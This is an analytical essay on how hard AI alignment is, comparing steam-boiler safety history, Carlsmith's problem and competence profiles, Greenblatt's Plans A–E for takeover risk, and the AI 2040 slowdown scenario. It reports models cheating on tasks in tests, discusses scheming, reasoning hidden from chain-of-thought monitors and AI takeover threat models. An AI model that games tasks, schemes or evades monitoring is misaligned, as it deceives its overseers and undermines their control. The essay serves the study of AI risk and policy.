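Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and is said to have crashed into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine being given Cugnot's task in 1765, knowing a lot about pumps but never having heard of brakes, when any mistake would kill them.

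He describes two ways to fail. In one, a developer aligns a model that is nearly powerful enough to kill everyone and then scales it up. The alignment methods stop working, but the new model still passes the tests, so nobody gets the chance to fix the problem with a little tinkering. In the other, the developer knows how to align a superintelligence but doesn't take the time, because it fears a competitor or its chief executive wants power.

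Several readers answered that the first of these stories is just one way alignment could be hard. One thought that Olah's chart, read charitably, already includes such problems. Another took "steam-engine world" to mean a world where people do not have to succeed on the first critical try. A third thought Olah meant a world where methods like today's keep working all the way to superintelligence, so anyone who expects them to fail is saying that alignment is harder than the steam engine.

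This is a good reply to the story about methods that stop working. If an alignment method fails on a more capable model, the failure is a fact about the method and the model, and even the most patient developer would have to deal with it. But the reply does not answer the story about the developer in a hurry, who already has a method that works. If that developer's impatience made alignment harder, alignment would become harder whenever a rival raised more money, even if nothing that researchers study had changed.

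*Ten Levels* says in a footnote that its scale measures the difficulty of technical alignment, not of surviving AI overall. Its easy levels therefore list reckless developers, misuse and institutional mistakes as the main dangers. Hubinger and Dickens draw much the same distinction, since each can imagine people failing at an easy problem, but they disagree about how likely that is. Dickens's critics use "hard" more broadly, at least in counting the single try as part of the difficulty, so they read his title as a contradiction.

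His numbers suggest that the technical story accounts for most of his pessimism. If alignment is easy and the methods also carry over to superintelligence, his off-the-cuff estimate of the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone is 10 percent. That is a dreadful risk, but it is too low to support "we likely still die". He gets to "likely" by adding the chance that the methods don't carry over, which his critics call difficulty. If they all agreed on what "difficulty" means, they might not disagree very much about the risk.

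Hubinger and Dickens may also have different people in mind. Hubinger adapted his essay from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and when he writes that "we" are up to the challenge, he could mean the company, the field or humanity. Dickens says that governments and AI developers in general are not up to it, and that none of the leading companies has credibly shown that it would do the right thing. One could be confident about one careful laboratory and still be pessimistic about its competitors, any of which might build the first superintelligence.

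Evidence from 2026 partly supports Dickens. Cheating on tasks is the kind of easily detected fault that Hubinger places in the trivial or steam-engine world, yet in Gray Swan's tests one of Google's models still cheated most of the time, while OpenAI's best model rarely did. At least one leading developer was therefore selling a product with an easy problem unsolved, though Google might be more careful with a system that could kill people.

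### Boilers after the safety valve

Real boilers offer a partial test, because people knew how to prevent explosions long before they stopped having them. Dearnaley reduces steam safety to never letting the pressure get high enough to burst the boiler. The safety valve, which prevents this by letting steam out when the pressure rises too far, is older than the steam engine. Denis Papin fitted one to a pressure cooker in about 1680.

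Part of the remaining difficulty was technical. Boiler makers had poor iron and no good theory of heat, and rust could weaken a boiler until it failed at a pressure it had once withstood. But a safety valve works only if the crew leaves it alone, and steamboat engineers sometimes weighted it down to gain speed.

In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prison camps. One of its boilers had started to leak a few days earlier. The army was paying by the head to transport the soldiers, and the captain accepted a quick patch because they might have gone to other boats during a longer repair. Historians still disagree about the exact cause of the explosion, but the captain's choice is very close to Dickens's second story, since he turned down a safer option to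 avoid losing business.

Congress had already passed a law in 1852 that required inspectors to test steamboats' boilers under pressure and to license their engineers. Owners, who lost money whenever a boat stood idle, no longer decided alone whether its boiler was fit for use. The law didn't stop a captain from taking a risk between inspections, as the *Sultana* shows. On land, private bodies did much of the early inspection. One was the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which had to pay when a boiler it had insured blew up. No insurer could do the same for superintelligence, because the worst accident would leave no one alive to pay.

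Explosions continued after 1900, the date by which Dearnaley considers steam engines reasonably safe. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded with legal rules for boiler construction, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code for the whole country a few years later. As in many other cases, the rules came after the deaths. A steam-engine level of difficulty therefore meant about two centuries of fatal accidents, with people still alive after each one who could improve the rules.

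By Dearnaley's very rough estimates, inspectors did about two-thirds of the work of making steam boilers safe, or 10,000–20,000 of 15,000–30,000 person-years. Scientists and engineers working on the valves, the metal and the theory did the other 5,000–10,000. Steam safety therefore looks about a third as hard if we count only the technical work as it does if we count all of it. If owners had never cut corners, they would have needed far fewer inspections, though still some, since even a conscientious owner can miss a crack.

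## Carlsmith's division between the problem and our competence

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, separates the technical facts about alignment, which he calls the problem profile, from civilization's ability to cope with them, which he calls the competence profile. He says that nature sets the problem profile, so people can be uncertain about it but cannot change it, while the competence profile is much more "up to us".

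Carlsmith gives three examples of facts about the problem that don't depend on our competence. The first is which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme by default, where scheming means behaving well to gain power later. The second is how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. The third is which errors in a training signal produce which kinds of misalignment. His examples of competence include a company's caution, tests for dangerous abilities, and governments that enforce safety rules.

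Carlsmith's standard of success is avoiding "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions come to dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he counts two outcomes as avoiding failure. "Victory" means also getting the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" means giving some of them up. A civilization could therefore survive an alignment problem with no technical solution, the "impossible" end of Olah's scale, by never building the dangerous system.

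### What competence consists of

Carlsmith describes each developer by its capability frontier and its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed, and the safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer fails when its frontier passes the end of its safety range. "Safely" can be defined using any maximum probability of failure, so Russell's limit would give a company a much shorter safety range than Yudkowsky's limit would.

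Three "security factors" keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control of an AI's motives or stronger computer security that leaves a rogue AI fewer options. Risk evaluation uses tests, forecasts and safety cases to estimate where the frontier and the end of the range are. Capability restraint holds the frontier back through one company's caution, an agreement between rivals, limits on computing power or government enforcement.

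Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, but only a weak flashlight to find it. The lamp represents safety progress, the flashlight represents risk evaluation, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear represents restraint. A shortage of any one can be fatal. For example, a powerful lamp doesn't help against slime that nobody has noticed.

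General social capacity, which Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", supports these factors. It covers wealth, health, education, the quality of public debate, trustworthy institutions, and virtues such as prudence and integrity. Dath ilan has an enormous amount of it. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith doubts that people worried about AI should concentrate on it, because its effect on the risk is so diffuse. He would rather use AI to strengthen the security factors directly, while it is capable enough to help a great deal but not yet able to overpower humanity. He admits that this period may be very short or may never come. In his worst scenarios, AI speeds up research on more capable AI and pushes the frontier past the safety range before safety work can catch up.

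A reader of that essay pointed out that "safety range" is ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable one it could handle given how well its staff actually work together. The reader thought that no company of more than about ten people ever does everything right in a new field, so a company could stay within its range in the first sense and still cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that he had already acknowledged the gap between what a developer can do safely and what it will do. He had tried more complicated versions of the model and preferred the simple one.

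Competence also depends on what each actor expects of the others. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too, since 50 percent is better than 60. But if the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50, so you may well prefer to hold back too.

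The same technology and preferences can therefore lead either to a race or to a slow and much safer build-up, and in both cases neither country would want to change course alone. Russell's reluctant company heads may be in this position. Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is so favourable. A government that does not believe in the danger might race whatever its rival does and refuse an agreement to slow down.

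### Adding up the profiles

Nobody knows which problem profile we face, so Carlsmith averages over the possibilities. He states the rule in words, and as a formula it is

P(avoiding failure) = Σᵢ P(profile i) × P(avoiding failure | profile i),

where the sum covers every profile we might face. The first term in each product expresses uncertainty about the technical facts, and the second expresses how well a civilization would cope if those were the facts.

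Suppose there are only two possible profiles, an easy one with a probability of 60 percent and a hard one with 40 percent. A weak civilization copes with the easy profile 80 percent of the time and the hard one 10 percent of the time. A strong civilization manages 95 and 60 percent. All these numbers are invented. The totals are

weak: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.52

strong: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81

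The strong civilization gains 29 percentage points, and 20 of them come from the hard profile, even though it is less likely. The weak civilization would usually survive an easy problem, so extra competence makes less difference there.

If new evidence raised the probability of the hard profile to 80 percent, the weak civilization's chance would fall to 24 percent and the strong one's to 67 percent, although neither civilization had changed. Two forecasters who say 52 and 24 percent might therefore agree about a civilization's competence and disagree only about how hard the problem is. The formula also helps to separate evidence about the problem from evidence about competence. When Hubinger lowered his estimate that training on text would cause catastrophic misalignment, he revised the probability of a profile. OpenAI's pauses are evidence about how a civilization copes. Dickens's 10 percent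 risk for an easy problem amounts to an estimate that a civilization like ours copes with an easy profile 90 percent of the time.

The formula also explains why Carlsmith wants people to improve competence wherever a little more effort would do the most good, rather than all preparing for the worst case. In the example, raising the weak civilization's chance on the easy profile from 80 to 90 percent adds 6 points to the total, while a ten-point gain on the hard profile adds 4. He imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence able to take over the world. A civilization that prepared mainly for this might end up with a coercive world government, which has dangers of its own. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to dying if it is. These views are compatible because ten points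 on a hard profile may take much less effort to gain than ten on an easy one.

### Does nature set the problem profile?

The formula depends on a clean division, but not all of Carlsmith's own examples fit it. The clearest problem is what developers give up to keep an AI's reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can search those steps for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, but this requires extra computing or slightly lowers capability.

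The extra computing power that readable reasoning requires is at least partly a technical fact, but the resulting competitive disadvantage depends on what other developers do. A company that accepted this requirement might lose its business if five rivals refused to, but if a law imposed it on every developer, no company would lose customers to a less careful one. Dath ilan has one project and no rivals, so readable reasoning would use some computing power there without making the project less competitive. The "competitiveness hit" that Carlsmith assigns to nature would therefore be zero in dath ilan and possibly ruinous here, even if the machines were identical.

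Carlsmith's later work comes close to separating technical difficulty from competitive pressure. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats whether developers can keep a very capable AI's reasoning readable as a separate question from whether doing so is competitive. Carlsmith expects readable reasoning to carry a significant "tax" eventually, but he thinks the tax may sometimes be worth accepting and hopes that customers who want transparency will push companies towards it. In his essay on what it means to solve the problem, he likewise writes that the sacrifices safety requires have to be small enough "given the actual competitive landscape". The competitive landscape has to fall outside the problem profile, which could include only the technical burden.

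Even the technical difficulty partly depends on developers' earlier choices. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on this issue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent, and found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing anything down. Companies choose their models' architecture, though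 they can do little about the effect of intelligence.

The example about scheming has a similar weakness, because "by default" needs a baseline. It presumably means what happens if developers take no special measures against scheming, but a measure that is special at one company can be routine at another. Once a company routinely uses the kind of training fix that Leike described, its default changes even though nature stays the same. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that AIs' motives are shaped "by default, by much more active human effort" than the motives of an uploaded human brain. This default already includes a lot of human effort, and the amount varies between developers.

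Carlsmith's third example holds up best. Suppose people reward an AI for cheating they didn't detect. The AI might learn only to cheat on similar tasks, or it might also become willing to seize power. Which of these happens depends on how training works, and he says the question is still open. People's competence affects how often they make such mistakes, but not what a given mistake leads to.

### A list of what each method would do

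This suggests a way to fix the other two examples. The problem profile could be a long list of conditional facts, each stating what would happen if somebody used a particular method on a particular system. The list would be the same for every civilization, whichever methods it chose. It could include "this training procedure, applied to this model, produces a schemer in three runs out of ten" rather than "scheming arises by default." It could also include how much extra computing a readable design needs, but not how many customers its developer would lose.

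The invented civilizations can illustrate the repair. Suppose there are only two methods, one rushed and one slow:

| | Easy profile | Hard profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed method | 80% | 10% |
| Slow method | 95% | 60% |

The weak civilization always uses the rushed method, and the strong one always uses the slow method. The same four numbers apply to both, so their chances of 52 and 81 percent differ only because of the method they choose. A civilization that used the slow method half the time would have a 66.5 percent chance.

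There may also be facts that no amount of effort could change. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, another essay in Carlsmith's series, suggests that AI may be inherently better at automating capabilities research than alignment research. Developers can check progress on capabilities with objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas progress on alignment ultimately depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. If the reader is right, this disadvantage belongs in the problem profile, and trying harder to automate alignment research would not remove it. People could still limit its effect by slowing capabilities research. Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely on fairly hard profiles if AI speeds up only capabilities research and nobody restrains it.

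Two teams might follow the same alignment procedure and get different results because only one checked its data. The outcome can even depend on people outside the team, since one company's well-aligned AI does not prevent a catastrophe if a rival's AI escapes. Carlsmith lists the interactions between different actors' risks among the complications he leaves out. To make every entry on the list definite, a description would have to include the team, its budget and what its rivals were doing, and many entries would then no longer look much like technical facts about alignment.

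Still, the division works well enough for many purposes. For example, if a procedure produces schemers however carefully people carry it out, that is a fact about the problem, and a company's decision to use it anyway is a fact about the company's competence.

### Better and worse civilizations

To decide whether a new test or a stronger law is worth having, Carlsmith only has to ask whether a civilization with it would do better than the same civilization without it. He doesn't need to imagine a civilization near the top of the possible range, like Yudkowsky's dath ilan. He can also consider one advantage at a time, which a comparison with dath ilan does not allow.

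In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith imagines an ideal world where slow-downs bind everyone, begin and end for good reasons, and have no side effects beyond the delay. He uses it to ask how long a wise civilization would wait, not how hard alignment is. Delay has drawbacks even there, because people keep dying and other catastrophes remain possible. He puts the ordinary risk of death at about 0.75 percent per person per year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent per year. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects such a world to wait for at least several years.

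The ideal civilization would not wait for the risk to fall to Russell's one in 100 million, because long before then the yearly reduction in risk would be smaller than the other risks it faced. Carlsmith calls an ideal of this kind "importantly – indeed, maybe dangerously – distant from the practical reality". In practice, an attempt at restraint that would help a wise civilization could harm a less competent one by concentrating power in a few hands or giving authoritarian governments an advantage.

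Carlsmith often treats hardness and competence as if each were a single scale, but admits that this is a simplification, since a strategy such as concentrating on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) might succeed on one problem profile and fail on another. A civilization that was excellent at interpretability but unable to slow down would do better than a patient but technically mediocre one if readable internals were enough for safety, and worse if researchers mainly needed time. Which has the better overall chance depends on how likely each profile is, so people who disagree about the technical facts may also disagree about which civilization is more competent.

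Carlsmith also concedes that any particular "we" can control only so much. A safety researcher, for example, cannot set export policy, and a government cannot make a rival state honest. So for almost everyone, much of what civilization as a whole could change is as fixed as the technology. His essay doesn't estimate how much each improvement in competence would help, whereas Greenblatt has given numerical estimates of the risk at five levels of political will.

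## Greenblatt's risk estimates at five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what people might do at five levels of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to reduce AI risk. The plans differ most obviously in lead time, which is how long a developer or coalition can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up.

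| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate closely across borders | About ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow rise in AI capabilities |
| B | The United States government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the rest of it | Whatever the team can manage with limited computing power |
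| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Under Plans C and D, people would try to make an AI trustworthy enough to take over the safety research, much as Leike proposes, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Greenblatt expects this handoff to be fast and perhaps "janky" under Plan C. Under Plan E hardly anyone is working on safety, so he thinks the priority there is to increase political will.

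Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The odds are about 13 to 1 against takeover under Plan A and 3 to 1 in favour of it under Plan E, a fortyfold difference. He holds the same view of how training can go wrong in both cases, so whether he expects people to manage alignment depends on who is trying. In Carlsmith's terms, he keeps the same beliefs about the problem profile and changes the competence profile.

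This is what Greenblatt means when he writes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer quotes him as adding that if the world were trying very hard, the risk would probably be even lower than in Plan A. The people in Plan A have ordinary abilities and governments, and they start late, yet he gives them a 93 percent chance of avoiding takeover. That is close to the 97 percent that Yudkowsky's readers worked out for dath ilan, which has a far more capable population and has had generations to prepare. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky must therefore disagree a good deal about the technical problem as well as about people.

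Economists measure elasticity by comparing the percentage change in one quantity with the percentage change in another. Nobody can calculate an elasticity in this sense from Greenblatt's figures, because there is no unit for how hard a civilization tries. His plans also differ in several ways, including the time and money available, the number of rivals and who is in charge, so it is hard to tell how much each affects the risk.

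Greenblatt's estimates are judgements, since there is no data on how often civilizations survive building superintelligence. Greenblatt is a good forecaster by the available standards, having come second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest about AI, but that contest covered events people could check within a year or so.

Based on these estimates, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, even though Plan A is much safer. A safety researcher can't bring about an international agreement but might make a hurried company somewhat safer, which is more valuable if companies are likely to be in a hurry.

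### The success curve

Thomas Larsen, a policy researcher, made the same point more generally during a debate about whether to halt AI development. He said that what matters is how the likelihood of aligning AI changes with the years of lead time people spend on it, a relationship called the success curve. People who agree about how well a rushed company would do can still disagree about how much ten more years would help, because they imagine curves of different shapes.

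Yudkowsky's logistic curve gives a rough idea of how much the shape matters. Greenblatt's estimated chance of success rises from 25 percent under Plan E to 93 percent under Plan A, which on a standard logistic curve means raising the input by about 3.7. Someone who thinks we start with a 0.09 percent chance could agree that Plan A would raise the input by that amount and still expect our chance to reach only about 3.5 percent. Greenblatt thinks a decade of international effort would make takeover unlikely, but this pessimist would still see catastrophe as almost certain and would expect only a much larger effort to help much.

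Larsen expects a large gain from having years or decades of lead time instead of none. He thinks people would have to believe a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed before giving up on Plan A. He said he and his colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respected about the shape of the curve. He has since led a project that works out one route along that curve in detail.

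### What Plan A would require

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story about the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Larsen had the final say on its content, and his five co-authors include Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

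In the story, the two countries agree in 2029 to pause all new training. Companies declare their large purchases and sales of chips, inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres, and by the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. Development resumes in 2030 at a controlled pace. Nearly all AI research is public, so outsiders can look for dangerous practices and companies in many countries can catch up. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the governments hold it at that level while people and AIs work on alignment. The governments can hold it there longer if the work takes more time than expected.

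Under the proposal, the two governments are not expected to trust each other. Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race could go faster than the old one. To prevent this, each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

Checking compliance would be expensive but wouldn't require especially advanced technology. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that governments could start immediately by sending people to touch the chips and confirm they were cold, and therefore switched off. But switched-off chips can't serve customers. He estimates that devices to monitor working data centres would cost single-digit billions of dollars to develop and would then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data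 centre. This is very little compared with what companies already spend on data centres.

The political requirements are much more demanding. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The scenario is therefore set in today's world, with only the American government made much wiser. That is a far smaller idealization than dath ilan, but American wisdom is probably the part of the story that most needs explaining.

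### Probably solvable, probably not in time

Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time. He thinks it would probably take more than a year, and he finds three months absurd. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers without AI help. But if they first built honest AI researchers of about human ability, and ran a billion of them at a hundred times human speed, he finds it plausible that the AIs could solve alignment in a few years.

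Greenblatt gives mundane examples of what developers would do with more time. Companies train models on some coding tasks that can't be completed honestly, which rewards cheating, and they are in too much of a hurry to remove them all. A slower developer could clean up its data, throw away a flawed model and start again, or refuse a design that was, say, five times as efficient but made the model's reasoning unreadable.

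These examples support a curve that rises steeply at the start, because much of the early work is already familiar and developers are not doing enough of it. They are weaker evidence about how the curve continues, because Kokotajlo's later steps depend on AI researchers discovering new methods, and he accepts that a fully reliable method might not exist.

Overall, he expects that we will not solve these problems in time. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

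### What the authors expect to happen

A supplement to the scenario comes closer to a published success curve. In it, Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, another author, for plans that governments might attempt from early 2029. These are Lifland's own medians, not results from the survey Larsen described. The plan letters have also changed meaning since Greenblatt's post. Plan B now involves sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and Plan D is a race in which developers spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety.

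The table gives the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, which is 100 percent minus Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding it. Takeoff here means the period between an AI that can automate coding and one that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Takeoff | Risk of takeover | Odds of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
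| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

All five authors think a race is more likely than Plan A. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range for Plan A, 5 to 20 percent, but that includes anything similar to Plan A.

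The overall risk implied by such a table is a weighted average like Carlsmith's, with plans in place of problem profiles, divided by the total probability of the plans included. The five ranges don't determine one answer, but they do limit it. Taking the odds within those ranges that give the lowest risk, the sum is

(0.15 × 28 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.25 × 75) / 0.90 ≈ 56 percent.

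The odds that give the highest risk lead to

(0.03 × 28 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.08 × 55 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.50 × 75) / 0.79 ≈ 67 percent.

Lifland's risks, combined with odds within these ranges, therefore give an overall risk of 56 to 67 percent, excluding a shutdown and other possibilities outside the table. The same beliefs about the technology give a risk of 28 percent if the world slows down together, as in Plan A, and around 60 percent in the world the authors expect.

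Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His colleagues' figures give some idea of the uncertainty. Greenblatt's estimate for his own Plan A is 7 percent, a quarter of Lifland's 28 percent. Part of the gap may arise because Greenblatt's plan includes ten years for safety, while Lifland took a median over better and worse ways of carrying out a plan with a six-year takeoff. But they probably also disagree about alignment itself.

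Avoiding AI takeover is also a modest standard of success. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover, but only a 42 percent chance of leading to what he calls a great future. Even if AI stays under human control, a dictator could use it to rule everyone else.

### Time is not the only thing on the axis

The length of takeoff alone doesn't explain Lifland's numbers. Takeoff is only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the risk is 15 percentage points lower. Moving from Plan C to C+ adds about five months but lowers the risk by only 5 more points. The amount of effort probably explains much of the difference. In the scenario's version of Plan C, the companies say they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety research and still stay ahead of China, whereas Plan D guarantees only 1 percent of their resources. Besides adding years, Plan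 A likewise adds open research and removes much of the conflict with China.

Kokotajlo's team has also seen people waste time in tabletop exercises, where participants play governments, companies and AIs. Of about a hundred exercises the team has run, around ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the governments restricted computing power without making research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment hardly advanced in several years. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and the AIs eventually took over.

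The exercises can help show how an agreement might break down, but not how hard alignment is, because whoever plays the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned. The failed games suggest that a year of delay should count for much less if nobody uses it.

### Slowing down or shutting down

Among people who want an agreement, the main alternative to Plan A is a shutdown, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S. Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a halt that would last until development could continue without risking human extinction, war over AI, or catastrophic misuse. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises governments against smaller first steps that would let research continue. Its reason is that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

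Some supporters of a shutdown think the two proposals are fairly similar. MIRI also wants people to build superintelligence eventually, and governments that had carried out all of Plan A would need only a few more steps to stop development altogether. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one AI 2040 author wrote that the alternative, Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

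Supporters of Plan A and MIRI's researchers disagree most about whether people should build AI as capable as the best human experts before solving alignment. Supporters want such AIs because they could do an enormous amount of safety research while remaining weak enough to contain. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail before this stage because the people in charge would approve an AI that seemed aligned but wasn't, leaving no honest AIs to do the research.

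Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI, probably early on, before they have had much practice. He and MIRI therefore agree on the weak point but differ over how often it would be fatal. The success curve should rise quickly once expert-level AIs start work if Kokotajlo is right, but it may stay low for decades if MIRI is right that those AIs can't safely provide the labour.

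One supporter of a longer halt suggested in the discussion that we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, ten years is hardly better than one. A halt of several decades might at least leave time for human enhancement, which MIRI's leaders favour. Larsen would presumably reply that this is the very strong pessimism he had in mind. Neither side has an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

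### Whether a long agreement would hold

A thirty-year plan is of little use if governments abandon it after ten years. Astral Codex Ten gives discouraging examples of how long international agreements last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 because of Russia's war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

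The AI 2040 team thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that even its own agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040. If the risk were constant from 2029, it would be about 6 percent per year, and the agreement would have a 15 percent chance of lasting thirty years. A constant rate is a crude assumption, since the risk could fall if governments learned to trust the agreement, or rise if they gradually forgot why they wanted it.

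An invented example shows how the shape of the curve and the strength of the agreement interact. Suppose that on a fast curve, researchers have an 80 percent chance of solving alignment in ten years and 90 percent in thirty. On a slow curve, the chances are 10 and 70 percent. A fragile agreement has a 50 percent chance of surviving each decade, and a durable one has a 90 percent chance. If we count any collapse as a failure, which is harsher than either side would be, the chances of success are:

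| | Ten-year plan | Thirty-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fast curve, fragile agreement | 40% | 11% |
| Fast curve, durable agreement | 72% | 66% |
| Slow curve, fragile agreement | 5% | 9% |
| Slow curve, durable agreement | 9% | 51% |

On these numbers, someone who expects a slow curve should prefer thirty years even if the agreement is fragile, although the chance of success is then very low. Someone who expects a fast curve should prefer ten years unless the agreement is extremely reliable. If the agreement had a 99 percent chance of surviving each decade, thirty years would give an 87 percent chance of success on the fast curve, compared with 79 percent for ten years.

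Waiting also creates risks unrelated to how long alignment takes. Alexander points out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university might eventually train an AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city. Once that happened, inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of breaking the agreement. He also mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, the kind of danger that would eventually force even Carlsmith's ideal world to stop waiting.

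A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed making a shutdown harder to reverse by having governments destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make advanced ones, and the machines those factories need. If the agreement then failed, the reader thought, rebuilding the industry and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. The reader also doubted that officials could control the spread of new algorithms, as Plan A requires, because a dangerous algorithm is much harder to recognize than a chip factory. A small agency would have to judge whether a company's harmless-looking paper had made its AI more dangerous, and then persuade a busy president to confront another country about it.

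One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A government with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little while everyone else had much larger public systems, but in a world that had given up advanced computing, those chips might let it build superintelligence first. The reader answered that two governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not try this, that spies would probably find out if they did, and that hidden chips would wear out after about five years.

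Kokotajlo currently thinks Plan A would be more politically feasible and more stable than a shutdown, but he told 80,000 Hours that nobody really knows what governments will accept once AI has transformed politics. He would favour something much closer to a shutdown if he became convinced that countries could keep an agreement for decades, and a faster plan if he became convinced that the United States and China could not trust each other even for ten years.

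## Whether naming a reference actor makes difficulty a fixed fact

The six attempts to say how hard alignment is differ in who they assume would do the work. In each, they are people as they actually are, with some advantages added and everything else unchanged.

| Case | Reference actor | Advantages added | Left as it is | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook from the future | Today's researchers | A finished textbook, or a century of retries | Ability, honesty, cooperation | Probably six months with the textbook, about a century with the retries |
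| Dath ilan | A fictional civilization of a billion people | Intelligence, unity, honest leaders, good judgement, generations of warning | Roughly Earth's technology, and only one try | About 97% (second-hand) |
| Adequate AI project | One organization on Earth | Trustworthy command, secrecy, security, good motives, the right mindset, a two-year lead | Rivals and governments | None |
| Olah's scale | Humanity as history records it | Time, public money, survivors who could learn from accidents | Ordinary ability, vanity and budgets | A label between "trivial" and "impossible" |
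| Carlsmith's two profiles | Our civilization, somewhat improved | More safety progress, better risk evaluation or more restraint | The technical facts | None |
| Five levels of political will | Today's governments and companies | Willingness to make sacrifices, and so lead time | Ability and technology | 7% to 75% risk of takeover |

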